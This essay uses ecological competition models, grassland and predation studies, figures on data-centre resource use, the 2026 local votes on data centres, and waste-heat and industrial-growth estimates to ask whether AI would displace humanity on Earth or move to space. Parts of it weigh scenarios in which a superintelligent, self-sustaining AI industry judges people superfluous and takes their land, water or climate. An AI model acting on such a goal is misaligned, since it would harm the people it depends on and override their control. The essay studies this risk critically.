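Making Earth a bad place for machines would not be enough either. *Population size in stochastic multi-patch ecological models* (2025) describes how movement between patches can sustain a population where it would otherwise die out, provided that it grows more in the better patch than it declines in the worse one. If people destroyed machines fast enough to shrink the AI population on Earth by 20% a year, an inflow of 27 units a year would still maintain about 133 of them.

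*Dispersal-enhanced resilience in two-patch metapopulations* (2023) finds that a little movement between two patches can even raise the total population above the sum of their carrying capacities, if the population grows faster in the patch with the larger capacity. This happens because the fast-growing patch quickly replaces its emigrants, while the surplus in the other patch dies off slowly.

These results assume that individuals move without regard to whether they will do better. That suits drifting seeds more than a superintelligence, which would have little reason to send machines to a planet where they lose money. But an AI could overcrowd Earth without making that mistake if it imported resources, just as a city that imports food can hold far more people than its own soil could feed. Electricity beamed from orbit or chips made on the Moon could sustain more machines on Earth than the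 planet's own resources would. In the model, these imports raise K_E itself, so the earlier example applies, in which only the carrying capacity of people's competitor goes up.

Some harm would reach Earth even if every AI in space stayed there. If each AI unit in space takes up γ of a human place, for instance by blocking sunlight, the test for recovery becomes αA_E + γA_S < K_H, where A_S is the AI population in space. With 75 of the 100 human places on Earth already taken and a million units in space, γ has to be below 0.000025. Each unit's effect on people would have to be extremely small, either without any intervention or because its builder took care to keep it small.

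### Where a well-informed population would settle

The usual theory of how animals choose between habitats is the ideal free distribution, which Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas worked out for birds around 1970. "Ideal" means that each animal can tell which habitat is best, and "free" means that it can settle there without penalty. Lecture notes from ICTP-SAIFR (2020), a research institute in São Paulo, state the same premise, that individuals disperse "in a way that maximizes fitness".

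The first arrivals all choose the richer habitat. As it fills, each newcomer does a little worse there, until it is no better than the poorer one, which is still empty. After that, newcomers settle in both, and the two habitats stay equally good.

Suppose a new machine earns 10% a year in empty space and 4% on an empty Earth, and both returns fall steadily to zero as each region fills with machines. An AI that builds wherever the return is higher will build only in space until space is 60% full and the return there has dropped to 4%. It will then build in both regions until both are full. When space is 80% full, both returns will be 2% and Earth will be half full.

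This matches Schmidhuber's forecast up to the 60% mark and Moravec's after that. A larger solar system would delay when Earth becomes attractive but would not change the final number of machines on Earth.

Neither of Fretwell and Lucas's assumptions fits AI exactly. AI starts on Earth, so machines would have to use resources to reach space, the richer habitat, and this would keep some of them on Earth for longer. Fretwell and Lucas also considered birds that defend territories. When the first arrivals keep others out of the best habitat, latecomers have to accept the poorer one sooner than they would if everyone could settle freely. If the first AIs in space claimed the best orbits and asteroids, a latecomer might turn to Earth while most of space was still empty. Unused room in space would do little to keep an AI away from Earth if the AI could not get access to it.

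The example allows one permanent exception. If the AI would lose more than it gained from building even its first machine on Earth, it would have no reason to build there, however full space became. The loss could come from effective defence, a penalty that others enforced or the AI's own preference for leaving people alone. Earth would then be a refuge, a place where the weaker competitor persists because the stronger one cannot or does not use it.

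### What makes a refuge hold

Amarasekare and Nisbet (2001), in *Spatial Heterogeneity, Source-Sink Dynamics, and the Local Coexistence of Competing Species*, analysed refuges in a system of two connected patches. In their first case, the stronger competitor lives only in patch 1, while the weaker one lives in both and moves between them. Patch 2 is the weaker competitor's refuge, and migrants from it keep arriving in patch 1, where the weaker competitor would otherwise lose to the stronger one.

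How well this works depends on how strongly the stronger competitor suppresses the weaker one. If its competition coefficient against the weaker species is between 1 and 2, the weaker species can recover from rarity at any rate of movement between the patches. Above 2, the weaker species can recover only if it moves slowly enough, because movement takes individuals out of the refuge and most of them die in patch 1. At a coefficient of 3, for example, its movement rate must stay below twice its growth rate, or it disappears from both patches.

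This arrangement seems to exist in nature. Amarasekare and Nisbet cite a study of two parasitic wasps that attack the same butterfly. The weaker competitor, which spreads more easily, was present in every butterfly population the researchers sampled, while the stronger one was missing from some.

The result changes when the stronger competitor can reach both patches and wins in both. Then the weaker one cannot recover at any rate of movement, because it has nowhere better to go. It can still persist if conditions differ enough to make it the better competitor in one of the patches, but even then, too much movement between patches may prevent it from persisting.

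A simulation in *On the principle of competitive exclusion in metapopulation models* (2014) shows that a competitor can persist while being almost absent from the patch it shares with its rival. Only one of the two competitors could migrate, and it survived by keeping another patch to itself. Its population was about 220 in that patch but only 0.02 in the shared one, where its rival's population was 248.

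*Nonlinear competition avoidance favors coexistence in microbial populations* (2026) describes another two-patch model, in which both species start in one patch and the second is empty. In this model, the species can coexist stably only if the weaker one escapes to the second patch and the stronger one does not follow.

In these models, empty territory protects a weak competitor that can reach it when the strong one cannot. Space reverses this, because machines can live there easily and people hardly at all. Machines are also already in the patch that people depend on. Anyone using patch models as evidence for coexistence has to show what would keep machines out of the human patch, not just that machines have another one.

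Levin's 1974 result comes closest to such a barrier. He showed that two identical patches can hold two competitors that could not share either one, as long as each species is established in a different patch and few individuals move between them. Each resident population keeps newcomers out because it outnumbers them. If people on Earth could keep AI out in the same way, the two might divide the solar system.

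The number of AI arrivals a human population can withstand depends on the coefficients. In the earlier example where the first to arrive wins, both carrying capacities were 100 and both coefficients were 1.5. If AI can grow by 10% a year, an established human population can survive an inflow of up to half an AI unit a year, though it shrinks. With a larger inflow, machines accumulate and reduce the human population, which makes room for more machines, until no people are left. An AI population of a million in space would exceed this limit by sending more than one unit in two million each year.

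A varied environment can also stop one competitor from advancing. Girardin (2019), in *The effect of random dispersal on competitive exclusion*, reviewed models in which two strong competitors hold neighbouring territories and compete at the border. In a uniform environment, when the two differ only in how fast they spread, the faster one gains ground in every case that mathematicians have solved. But differences in the environment can hold the border in place, and then both species persist. This could plausibly happen with humans and AI, since Earth and space differ enormously. However, the border holds in models where each competitor, once established, can keep the other out. If a few machines could take hold in the middle of human territory and multiply, a fixed border would do little to protect people.

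### Fertilised grasslands

Grassland experiments show what can happen when one competitor gains more from a new supply than another. When farmers or ecologists bring in fertiliser from outside, tall, fast-growing plants usually benefit most, then grow over the short plants and shade them. The closest parallel is an AI that uses resources from space to expand on Earth, though even this parallel is loose, because short plants can use fertiliser too. We can learn little from these experiments about growth that stays in space.

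The oldest of these experiments is Park Grass at Rothamsted, north of London. John Lawes started it in 1856 on an old hay meadow to find out which fertilisers produced the most hay. *Determinants of Species Richness in the Park Grass Experiment* (Crawley, Johnston and colleagues, 2005) compared its 97 plots, which had received different combinations of fertiliser and lime for up to 147 years. Each plot held between 3 and 44 plant species.

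Plots without nitrogen averaged 33.1 species, those given nitrogen as sodium nitrate averaged 26.7, and those given it as ammonium sulphate averaged 17.8. On the sodium nitrate plots, adding phosphorus lowered the average from 33.5 to 24.9.

Ammonium sulphate makes soil acidic, and the plot with three species had a pH of 3.6, so acidity explains part of the worst losses. Sodium nitrate does not acidify soil, but plots treated with it lost species too. Lawes did not assign treatments at random, and some combinations are missing, so it is hard to estimate precisely how much each cause contributed. The amount of hay alone explained only about 5% of the variation in species numbers.

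The damage spread to insects that eat neither grass nor fertiliser. Balfour, Harris and colleagues surveyed the same meadow in the summers of 2022 and 2023 and counted more than nine times as many bees on the untreated plots as on the most heavily fertilised ones (*Trade-off between pollinator-wildflower diversity & grassland yields*, 2025).

Some of the losses were reversible. Rothamsted stopped adding nitrogen to some plots in 1989, after more than 130 years. According to *The electronic Rothamsted Archive (e-RA)*, diversity on some of them has since returned to the level of plots that never received added nitrogen. Cleaner air also helped, by reducing the nitrogen that fell on the whole meadow. The returning plants presumably spread from plots a few metres away, which would be impossible for a species that had died out everywhere.

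Ecologists have disagreed about why fertiliser reduces the number of species. One explanation is shade. The other follows from Tilman's theory, which Park Grass helped to inspire (Silvertown, 2006, *The park grass experiment*). If plants coexist because different nutrients limit different species, then supplying plenty of one nutrient removes a way for them to differ.

Harpole and Tilman (2007), in *Grassland Species Loss Resulting from Reduced Niche Dimension*, tested the second idea by adding different combinations of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water to a Californian grassland. The more kinds of resource they added, the more species disappeared. Scitizen's first-hand account, *Too Much of Too Many Good Things* (2007), reports that a single introduced grass, *Bromus diandrus*, took over the richest plots and left the ground beneath it very dark, so the result fitted both explanations.

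In *Competition for light causes plant biodiversity loss after eutrophication*, Hautier, Niklaus and Hector (2009) tested whether fertiliser harms short plants directly or by helping taller plants shade them. They grew grassland communities in a greenhouse, fertilised them and put lamps below the tall plants to light the ones underneath. The extra light prevented the loss of species, so the short plants could evidently tolerate the fertiliser and had been dying from the shade.

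*Addition of multiple limiting resources reduces grassland diversity* (Harpole, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) strengthened the evidence for the other explanation with experiments in 45 grasslands across six continents. Researchers at each site added nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium with trace nutrients, alone and in every combination. Diversity fell further with each additional nutrient, and the losses grew over as many as eight years.

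Diversity declined by a similar amount at the 11 sites where adding several nutrients did not make the vegetation grow more, so extra shade is unlikely to have caused the decline there. At 31 of the 45 sites, the largest loss of diversity followed a combination of at least two nutrients, which suggests that no single nutrient caused it.

Eskelinen, Harpole and colleagues (2022), in *Light competition drives herbivore and nutrient effects on plant diversity*, tested added light outdoors, in sheep pastures at Bad Lauchstädt in Germany. In 2017, fertiliser reduced the number of species by 9.3%, and extra light offset the fall in diversity. In 2019, fertiliser reduced the number by 12.7%, but extra light did not help. Fertiliser had not made the vegetation denser that year, perhaps partly because of a severe drought, so it had added little shade for the lamps to offset.

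The pastures also showed that grazing can hold a dominant competitor in check. Where fences kept the sheep out, the number of species fell by 12.5%, and adding light under the canopy made up for part of the loss. The sheep had been protecting the short plants by eating the tall ones. They did this without reducing the soil's nutrients, so a rich supply need not lead to exclusion if someone or something keeps removing the competitor that benefits from it.

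The clearest outdoor result for shade comes from the Tibetan Plateau, where Tan, Xia and colleagues studied 48 plots for three years at an altitude of 3,200 metres (*Trait-Mediated Competition for Light Underpins Plant Diversity Loss Under Eutrophication*, 2025). They hung foil-wrapped lamps over the plots that received no extra light, so that any effect of the equipment itself would be the same in every plot.

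Plots given nitrogen alone lost 5.2 species on average. Those given both nitrogen and phosphorus lost 8.0, while total plant mass rose by 142% and light near the ground fell by 93%. Extra light restored the lost species in both cases, but it made no difference on unfertilised plots because shade had not been the problem there.

Both explanations probably hold, in proportions that vary with the site and the year, and both count against the idea that abundance protects the weaker side. If shade is the cause, a competitor can use its gains from one resource to take another. The loss of niches would mean that plenty of one resource makes competitors more alike in what they are short of. If an AI had unlimited solar power, something other than energy would limit its growth, and people might need that too.

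Crawley and colleagues point out, however, that across large regions, more productive land tends to support more plant species, whereas fertilising a single plot tends to reduce the number. Large regions contain many kinds of places, and their species have had a long time to adapt. So abundance and diversity can go together, but the fertiliser experiments are the better guide to a sudden increase in supply that one competitor can exploit much faster than the other.

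### Pigs, eagles and foxes

A population that lives on one resource can also devastate a species it hardly needs. On Santa Cruz Island, off California, golden eagles that had recently colonised the island got a large part of their food from wild pigs, but they also ate island foxes. *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter* notes that as few as seven eagles could have caused the foxes' original decline, and that the island had at least six nesting pairs.

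This is predation, so it is not evidence about competition for resources. It does show what can happen when a population harms one species while living off something else. A predator that lives mainly on foxes goes hungry as they become rare, which gives the survivors a chance to recover. Eagles that live on pigs can go on killing foxes until none are left. *Predation on endangered species by human-subsidized domestic cats on Tokunoshima Island* calls this effect of a plentiful prey species on a scarcer one hyper-predation. The pigs and foxes need not compete for anything, but more of one prey animal means less of the other, which *Where Dinner Roams*, a study of wild horses, wolves and cougars in British Columbia, calls apparent competition.

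An AI industry that relied mainly on resources in space would be just as independent of people. If its activities on Earth harmed people, their decline would not slow the industry down.

Removing the subsidy can also be dangerous. Conservationists on Santa Cruz removed both the pigs and most of the eagles. If they had removed the pigs first and left the eagles, the eagles might have turned to native prey and driven the foxes extinct. The evidence is a single nest from after the pigs were gone, where the eagles relied more on native animals, including foxes.

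## Which resources would humans and AI both need?

The competition coefficients in the models so far were invented. Their real size depends on which resources people and machines both use on Earth, and on how much each damages what the other needs.

The table compares five needs. A resource counts as replaceable if its user could get the same benefit another way, even at a higher cost.

| Resource | What people need it for | Can people replace it? | What AI needs it for | Can AI replace it? |
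|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supplies | Fertiliser, pumps, heating, industry | Not at today's population | Running and building machines | No, but it can generate power almost anywhere |
| Land under sunlight | Crops and pasture | Only a little | Solar panels | Yes, with other power sources or sites in space |
| Fresh water | Drinking, washing, crops | No | Cooling, making chips | Mostly |
| Minerals | Phosphorus and potassium for crops, metals for industry | Not phosphorus or potassium | Silicon, copper, gallium and many others | Some of them, or it can mine elsewhere |
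| A mild climate | Survival of bodies and crops | No | Easier cooling | Yes |

Eight billion human bodies run on an estimated 800 gigawatts, but people get that energy inefficiently. Farmers grow crops on roughly 16 million square kilometres. At an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, those fields receive about 3,600 times as much power as the people they feed use. Pasture covers about twice as much land as crops do.

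A solar panel turns about a fifth of the light it receives into electricity, while a good field turns perhaps 1% into plant matter, some of it inedible. If land went to whoever could get the most energy from it, farmers would lose it to solar panels almost everywhere. People could grow some food under lamps, but that would take a great deal of electricity.

Water is easier for machines to do without. A refrigerator-sized rack of AI servers will soon give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, according to the International Energy Agency's review *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Many operators remove heat by evaporating water because it is cheap, but they could use fans, sealed loops or seawater instead. These alternatives usually cost more or use more electricity.

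Human bodies and machines mostly need different minerals. Machines need metals that human industry also uses, but that human bodies need only in traces, if at all. Phosphorus is a partial exception because bones, DNA and every crop contain it, and so do the lithium iron phosphate batteries that many companies use to store electricity. For now, batteries use far less phosphorus than fertiliser does.

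Humans and AI differ most in the climate they need. Computer chips routinely run at 70 °C, but even healthy people die within hours once the wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity, stays above about 35 °C, because sweating no longer cools the body. Crops are vulnerable to heat too. The economists Wolfram Schlenker and Michael Roberts found in 2009 that American maize yields drop steeply above about 29 °C.

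AI's flexibility about resources makes it easier for AI to spare what people need, but it also removes a natural limit on depleting it. A machine industry that drained an aquifer could switch to seawater and keep growing, whereas a farmer who drained it would have to stop farming.

### Using up a resource and spoiling a habitat

Using up a resource harms only those who need it, but damaging a habitat can harm anything that lives there. A data centre that evaporates water from a shared aquifer uses up water a farmer needs. An industry that warmed the climate until wheat failed would ruin the same farmer without using any water or grain.

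Land plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, cites this as a believed cause of a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. Many of the victims were sea animals, which hardly competed with land plants for resources.

The competition equations allow for this because their coefficients include harm of any kind. Suppose people have a carrying capacity of 100 and AI has one of 250. Each AI unit reduces the room for people by half a person, mostly through side effects, while people have almost no effect on AI (α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 0.0002). Niche overlap is then only 0.01, but the fitness ratio is 0.008. Because the ratio is below the overlap, people can't recover once they are rare. Overlap can therefore be close to zero and still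 not protect the weaker side when almost all the harm runs one way.

The stronger competitor also has less reason to stop when its side effects mostly harm others. The yeasts in Gause's tubes made alcohol that slowed their own growth, which limited how much they produced. Machines that tolerate heat and bad air could harm people far more before harming themselves. Waste heat is the most general side effect, because almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat.

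### What data centres use now

People and firms build today's data centres, pay for them and can switch them off. Many of the centres also handle video, banking and email, so not all their consumption is due to AI.

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. They drew about 55 gigawatts on average, roughly a fifteenth of the power that human bodies use. The agency expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world demand.

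Data centres take a much larger share of electricity in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects that their share will be 11.8% in 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%, and attributes about a third of the growth in national demand over those six years to them.

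Other estimates are higher. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that American data centers use 256 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 6% of the national total, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. The forecaster BNEF expects that share to reach around 12% in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

These increases come even though the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. People run far more tasks, and harder ones, so more efficient AI doesn't necessarily leave more energy for humans.

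The same review describes shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and advanced chips, and predicts that the fast memory AI chips need will remain in short supply until at least the end of 2027. The AI industry is therefore still limited by things that people make on Earth, not by sunlight beyond it.

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, gives the newest global estimate for water and land. The water footprint of data centres' electricity could reach 9.3 trillion litres a year by 2030, according to Sustainability Online's *Data centres' water footprint could match needs of 1.3 billion people*. That would equal about 20 litres a day for each of 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, a bare minimum for drinking, cooking and washing. It would be about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water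 that humanity withdraws each year, mostly for farming.

*Energy, Water Use and Pollution of AI and Data Centers* (Borenstein, 2026) notes that the estimate leaves out the water used to cool data centres. This omission may not matter much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres in 2023, while generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion. Together, these equal about 0.2% of the fresh water the country withdraws.

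The land footprint will exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030, according to *UN Scientists*, a summary from the UN's information service, UNRIC. That is twice the size of metropolitan Jakarta, but only about 0.01% of the world's land.

On these figures, data centres are far from displacing humanity. But they are concentrated in a few places, so national averages understate their local effect. EPRI, an electricity research institute, expects that data centres could use more than 20% of the electricity in seven additional American states by 2030, including Oregon, Iowa and Arizona.

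### The votes of November 2026

Americans have started to settle disputes over these resources by voting. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one result went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other towns approved outright bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

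Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the ballot measures on data centres, and that 77% of voters opposed data centre development. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Opponents also worry about water, noise and air pollution.

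The IEA points out that new demand can raise prices where electricity is scarce but lower them where power stations and grids have spare capacity, so the complaint about higher bills is only sometimes right.

By 13 November 2026, voters had decided 47 measures related to data centres that year, 46 of which limited data centres (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, will vote on whether to pause new data centres for 180 days. On 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on whether to ban projects that use 25 megawatts or more.

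The votes show that people can still keep this industry out of particular places. Local bans have less effect on the industry's total size, since a company that Conneaut turns away can look for a site elsewhere, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres. The bans work because companies need permits and obey courts, so a ban would keep out an autonomous AI industry only if someone could enforce it.

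### Does AI compete with people at all?

Shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Richards and colleagues argued that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its climate or habitat, and that "AI as it stands" does none of these to humans. People supply AI with its energy, materials, chips and networks, and it can't maintain itself without people. Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, so mutual benefit is far more likely than competition.

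This accurately describes today's AI. The dispute in Ohio is between people who want to use electricity and land for different purposes. A household may pay just as much for its electricity either way, but the owners, regulators and voters who could change that are all human.

The objection is much weaker as a forecast. Richards and colleagues concede that if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, a superintelligent AI could perhaps decide that people were superfluous or a drain on resources. They considered such an economy unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was developing much more slowly than AI software. They also expected each major step towards it to give people a chance to intervene. Robots have improved quickly since then, and people may not intervene, because each step towards automation is profitable for someone.

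Their argument is also hard to combine with the claim that AI will leave, because an AI would need that same automation to build an industry in the asteroid belt without human help. The AI's dependence on people might protect them until it has that automation, and its departure might protect them afterwards, but they can't have both protections at once. People would be most exposed if AI could run its own industry on Earth well before it had built much of one in space.

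### Computers in orbit

Companies have begun to put AI hardware in space, on a tiny scale. The Chinese company ADA Space and its partner Zhejiang Lab launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025. That November, the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use by the thousand. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. For now, people build all this hardware on Earth.

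Space is attractive for its sunlight. According to *The Limits to AIs*, a panel in a suitable orbit receives about 1,360 watts per square metre almost continuously, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. The figure for Earth is a little low for the sunniest deserts, which average nearer 300.

Cooling is difficult in orbit, even though space is cold, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can only radiate it. A perfect radiator at 27 °C gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 1.1 square kilometres of two-sided panel. The solar panels to power it would cover more than three times that area, so heat doesn't rule out such a station. But the radiators and their pumps and pipes add weight.

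Radiation damages chips and corrupts data. Google's engineers tested their AI chips in a proton beam and found that the memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to malfunction only after nearly three times the dose they expected over a five-year mission. Operators can use shielding and spare parts, but both add weight.

The remaining obstacle is launch cost. Google's engineers estimated that orbital data centres could compete on cost if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. When they made the estimate, launches cost well over $1,000 per kilogram.

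If the price falls, orbital data centres could relieve some pressure on Earth's land and water. While chips are scarce, each one a company sends into orbit means one fewer drawing power on Earth. If chip factories catch up with demand, companies could fill data centres both in orbit and on Earth.

### Bardi's treeline

Ugo Bardi, a chemist who taught at the University of Florence, expects this migration to separate AI from people for good. In *The Limits to AIs*, which he wrote with the AI model Claude, he compares the two to trees and grass, which both need sunlight. Trees usually win the competition for light by shading the grass, but they can't survive above a certain height on a mountain, so grass can grow there without competing with them.

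Bardi accepts that humans and AI would compete for land, which machines would want for solar panels and people would want for crops, so people risk being "paneled out". But panels do badly under the clouds of rainforests and monsoon regions, and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for solar power but decent for people. Panels and data centres also need scarce minerals, so he argues that AIs would build them where sunlight is strongest, in deserts and above all in orbit.

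Bardi's version of the claim is more careful than most because it gives a reason why AI would avoid particular land. But his comparison with a treeline is weak, because trees can't grow beyond the treeline, while solar panels still work in a cloudy valley. The botanist Christian Körner found that treelines around the world lie where the growing season averages about 6 °C, since trees can hardly form new tissue in colder conditions. Bardi acknowledges that AIs could cover cloudy places with panels at lower efficiency, so his border marks only where they would have better options elsewhere.

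The availability of sunnier places has not so far stopped people from installing solar panels in cloudy countries. A panel in Germany produces roughly half as much electricity as one in the Sahara, yet Germans had installed more than 100 gigawatts of panels by the end of 2025 because they were still worth having at home.

Bardi's argument therefore depends mainly on minerals being scarce, which may not be enough to support it. He says that solar panels mainly require silicon and aluminium, which are two of the three most abundant elements in Earth's crust. Computer chips need rarer materials, but a shortage of those would give AI a reason to come to Earth, where geological processes have concentrated them into ores. Bardi himself expects AIs to mine whatever people have left in the ground.

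His border would also be hard on people. It would leave them the temperate and polar regions, although about two in five people now live in the tropics. He expects them to recycle metal from the ruins of their former civilisation, and possibly to return to a purely agricultural society with a smaller population. Such a society might recover from a famine or an epidemic if the border stayed in place, but it could do almost nothing to defend the border if AI began to want the humans' land.

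Cheaper solar panels or a new supply of minerals from the Moon could shift the border of AI's territory by making it worthwhile to cover land that had been too cloudy. Treelines shift in a similar way as mountains warm. Trees in many places are climbing into the meadows above them, and plants that already live near the summit have nowhere higher to go.

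## Would AI fill the Earth before moving to space?

Bardi's border between human and machine territory depends on where an AI would prefer to build if it could build anywhere. But an AI industry would begin on Earth, where the mines, factories, power stations and launch pads are. If it grew large here before it could make much in space, people could lose their farmland or a livable climate while nearly all the Sun's light was still unused.

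Growth in space does not by itself stop industry from filling the Earth. Suppose an industry in space starts at a thousandth of the size of the one on Earth, and both double every year. After ten years, both are about a thousand times larger, and the space industry is still a thousandth of the size of Earth's. If the space industry doubles every six months instead, it catches up in ten years, but by then the industry on Earth has still grown about a thousandfold.

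Whether people could survive ten doublings of the industry depends on how large it was at the start and how each doubling affects them. The easiest effect to calculate is waste heat, which roughly equals the energy the machines use.

### How much heat Earth can take

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. One per cent of that sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is 60 times present energy use, or about six doublings. Averaged over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres of surface, it is about 2.4 watts per square metre.

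Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added at 2.7. Six doublings would raise waste heat to about 2.6 watts per square metre, almost as much as the warming effect of those gases.

A warm planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the simplest formula for the warming is

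ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1].

T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, and q is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight. If q is 0.01, the formula gives 0.7 °C of warming. The true figure would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With the feedbacks that climate models usually include, the warming would eventually be nearer 2 °C. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with simulations of waste heat over the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

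The table applies the formula to some higher levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss. Rapid warming of 6 °C might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Warming of 12 °C could make large parts of Earth too hot for most mammals, including people. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space. The time to reach each level is ln(multiple)/ln(1 + growth rate), starting from humanity's present energy use.

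| Warming | Share of absorbed sunlight | Watts per square metre | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 °C | 1% | 2.4 | 60 | 207 | 29 | 6 |
| 6 °C | 8.6% | 20 | 520 | 315 | 45 | 9 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 42 | 1,060 | 352 | 50 | 10 |
| 42 °C | 72% | 170 | 4,300 | 423 | 60 | 12 |

Energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1800, and if that trend continues, the heat it releases won't become a problem for centuries. If energy use instead doubled every year, only about three years would separate warming that people could adapt to from warming that might wreck most ecosystems.

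Balbi and Lingam's main result is that a planet stops being habitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year. They count from the start of industrial growth, which they place around 1800 for Earth. The table's method gives about 970 years from then to reach 6 °C, so the two calculations agree.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that growth of 15% a year would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to feed fusion reactors for roughly twice that long at the same growth rate, so fuel would not run out first. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if others agreed, though that doesn't affect the physics.

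The 67-year estimate needs two corrections. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy humanity uses. If only data centres' power use grew by 15% a year, from its present 55 gigawatts, it would take about 106 years to reach the same total. The calculation also leaves out Earth's natural greenhouse effect, which would bring boiling forward by about five years. They also ran a simulation in which solar panels cover Earth's surface by about 2100. It doesn't include agriculture, which would have ended by then.

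Solar panels on the ground can heat the planet less than reactors do, because the only heat they add comes from sunlight that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, a perfectly black panel turns all the sunlight it absorbs into power and replaces ground that reflects 30% of sunlight. It adds 0.3 watts of heat per watt of power. A black panel with a realistic efficiency of about 20% would add 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity on the same ground, and far less on dark ground.

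Solar panels also take up land. A good panel on a sunny site delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. At that rate, generating 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would take 30 million square kilometres, which is a fifth of all land and nearly twice the area of the world's crops. A solar-powered industry could therefore displace enough farmland to cause starvation before it made the Earth too hot for people.

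### How fast a robot industry could double

The years in the table depend on how quickly an industry run by AI could copy itself. The most detailed estimates come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work and estimates how quickly the remaining machinery could reproduce.

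Binder starts from American government tables that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Steel goes into machine tools, machine tools go into steelworks, and both need electricity. He adds the equipment that each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then finds the mix of sectors that can grow fastest if they reinvest everything. The mathematics is easier to see with a single sector:

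growth rate = (1 − a)/b − d.

Here a is the share of output that goes into materials and parts, b is the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. With invented figures of 0.5 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.05 for d, the growth rate is 0.575 a year and the industry doubles every 1.2 years. The calculation leaves out wages because the industry has no paid workers.

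With the real tables, Binder's robot economy doubles every 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a wartime emergency, and every nine months if they run nonstop. These figures account for robots at $30,000 each, the computers to run them, poorer ores, a costlier energy supply and construction delays. If some output goes to consumption instead of new factories, the doubling time rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. Apart from the automation itself, he assumes today's technology.

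Today's economy could not grow that fast immediately. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of American output to about 17%, and Binder thinks this shift would take several years. Giving up fossil fuels would also slow growth. A solar-powered version grows at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79, before he accounts for construction delays and poorer ores.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, also estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Unlike most critics, David Manheim thinks the paper underestimates how much AI could achieve earlier by directing human workers. He says it assumes worker quality follows a bell curve, when the best workers may be many times better than average.

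Several of these arguments also use the example of animals and microbes, some of which double in days or hours. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while a factory on bare ground has to start with ore.

In his fourth instalment, Binder avoids the analogy by asking how quickly a power supply could generate as much energy as it took to build. He designs a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil. It unrolls across the ground, is held down by steel staples, and lasts only a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. After he adds the factories and a range of delays, the shortest doubling time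 is between ten days and a month.

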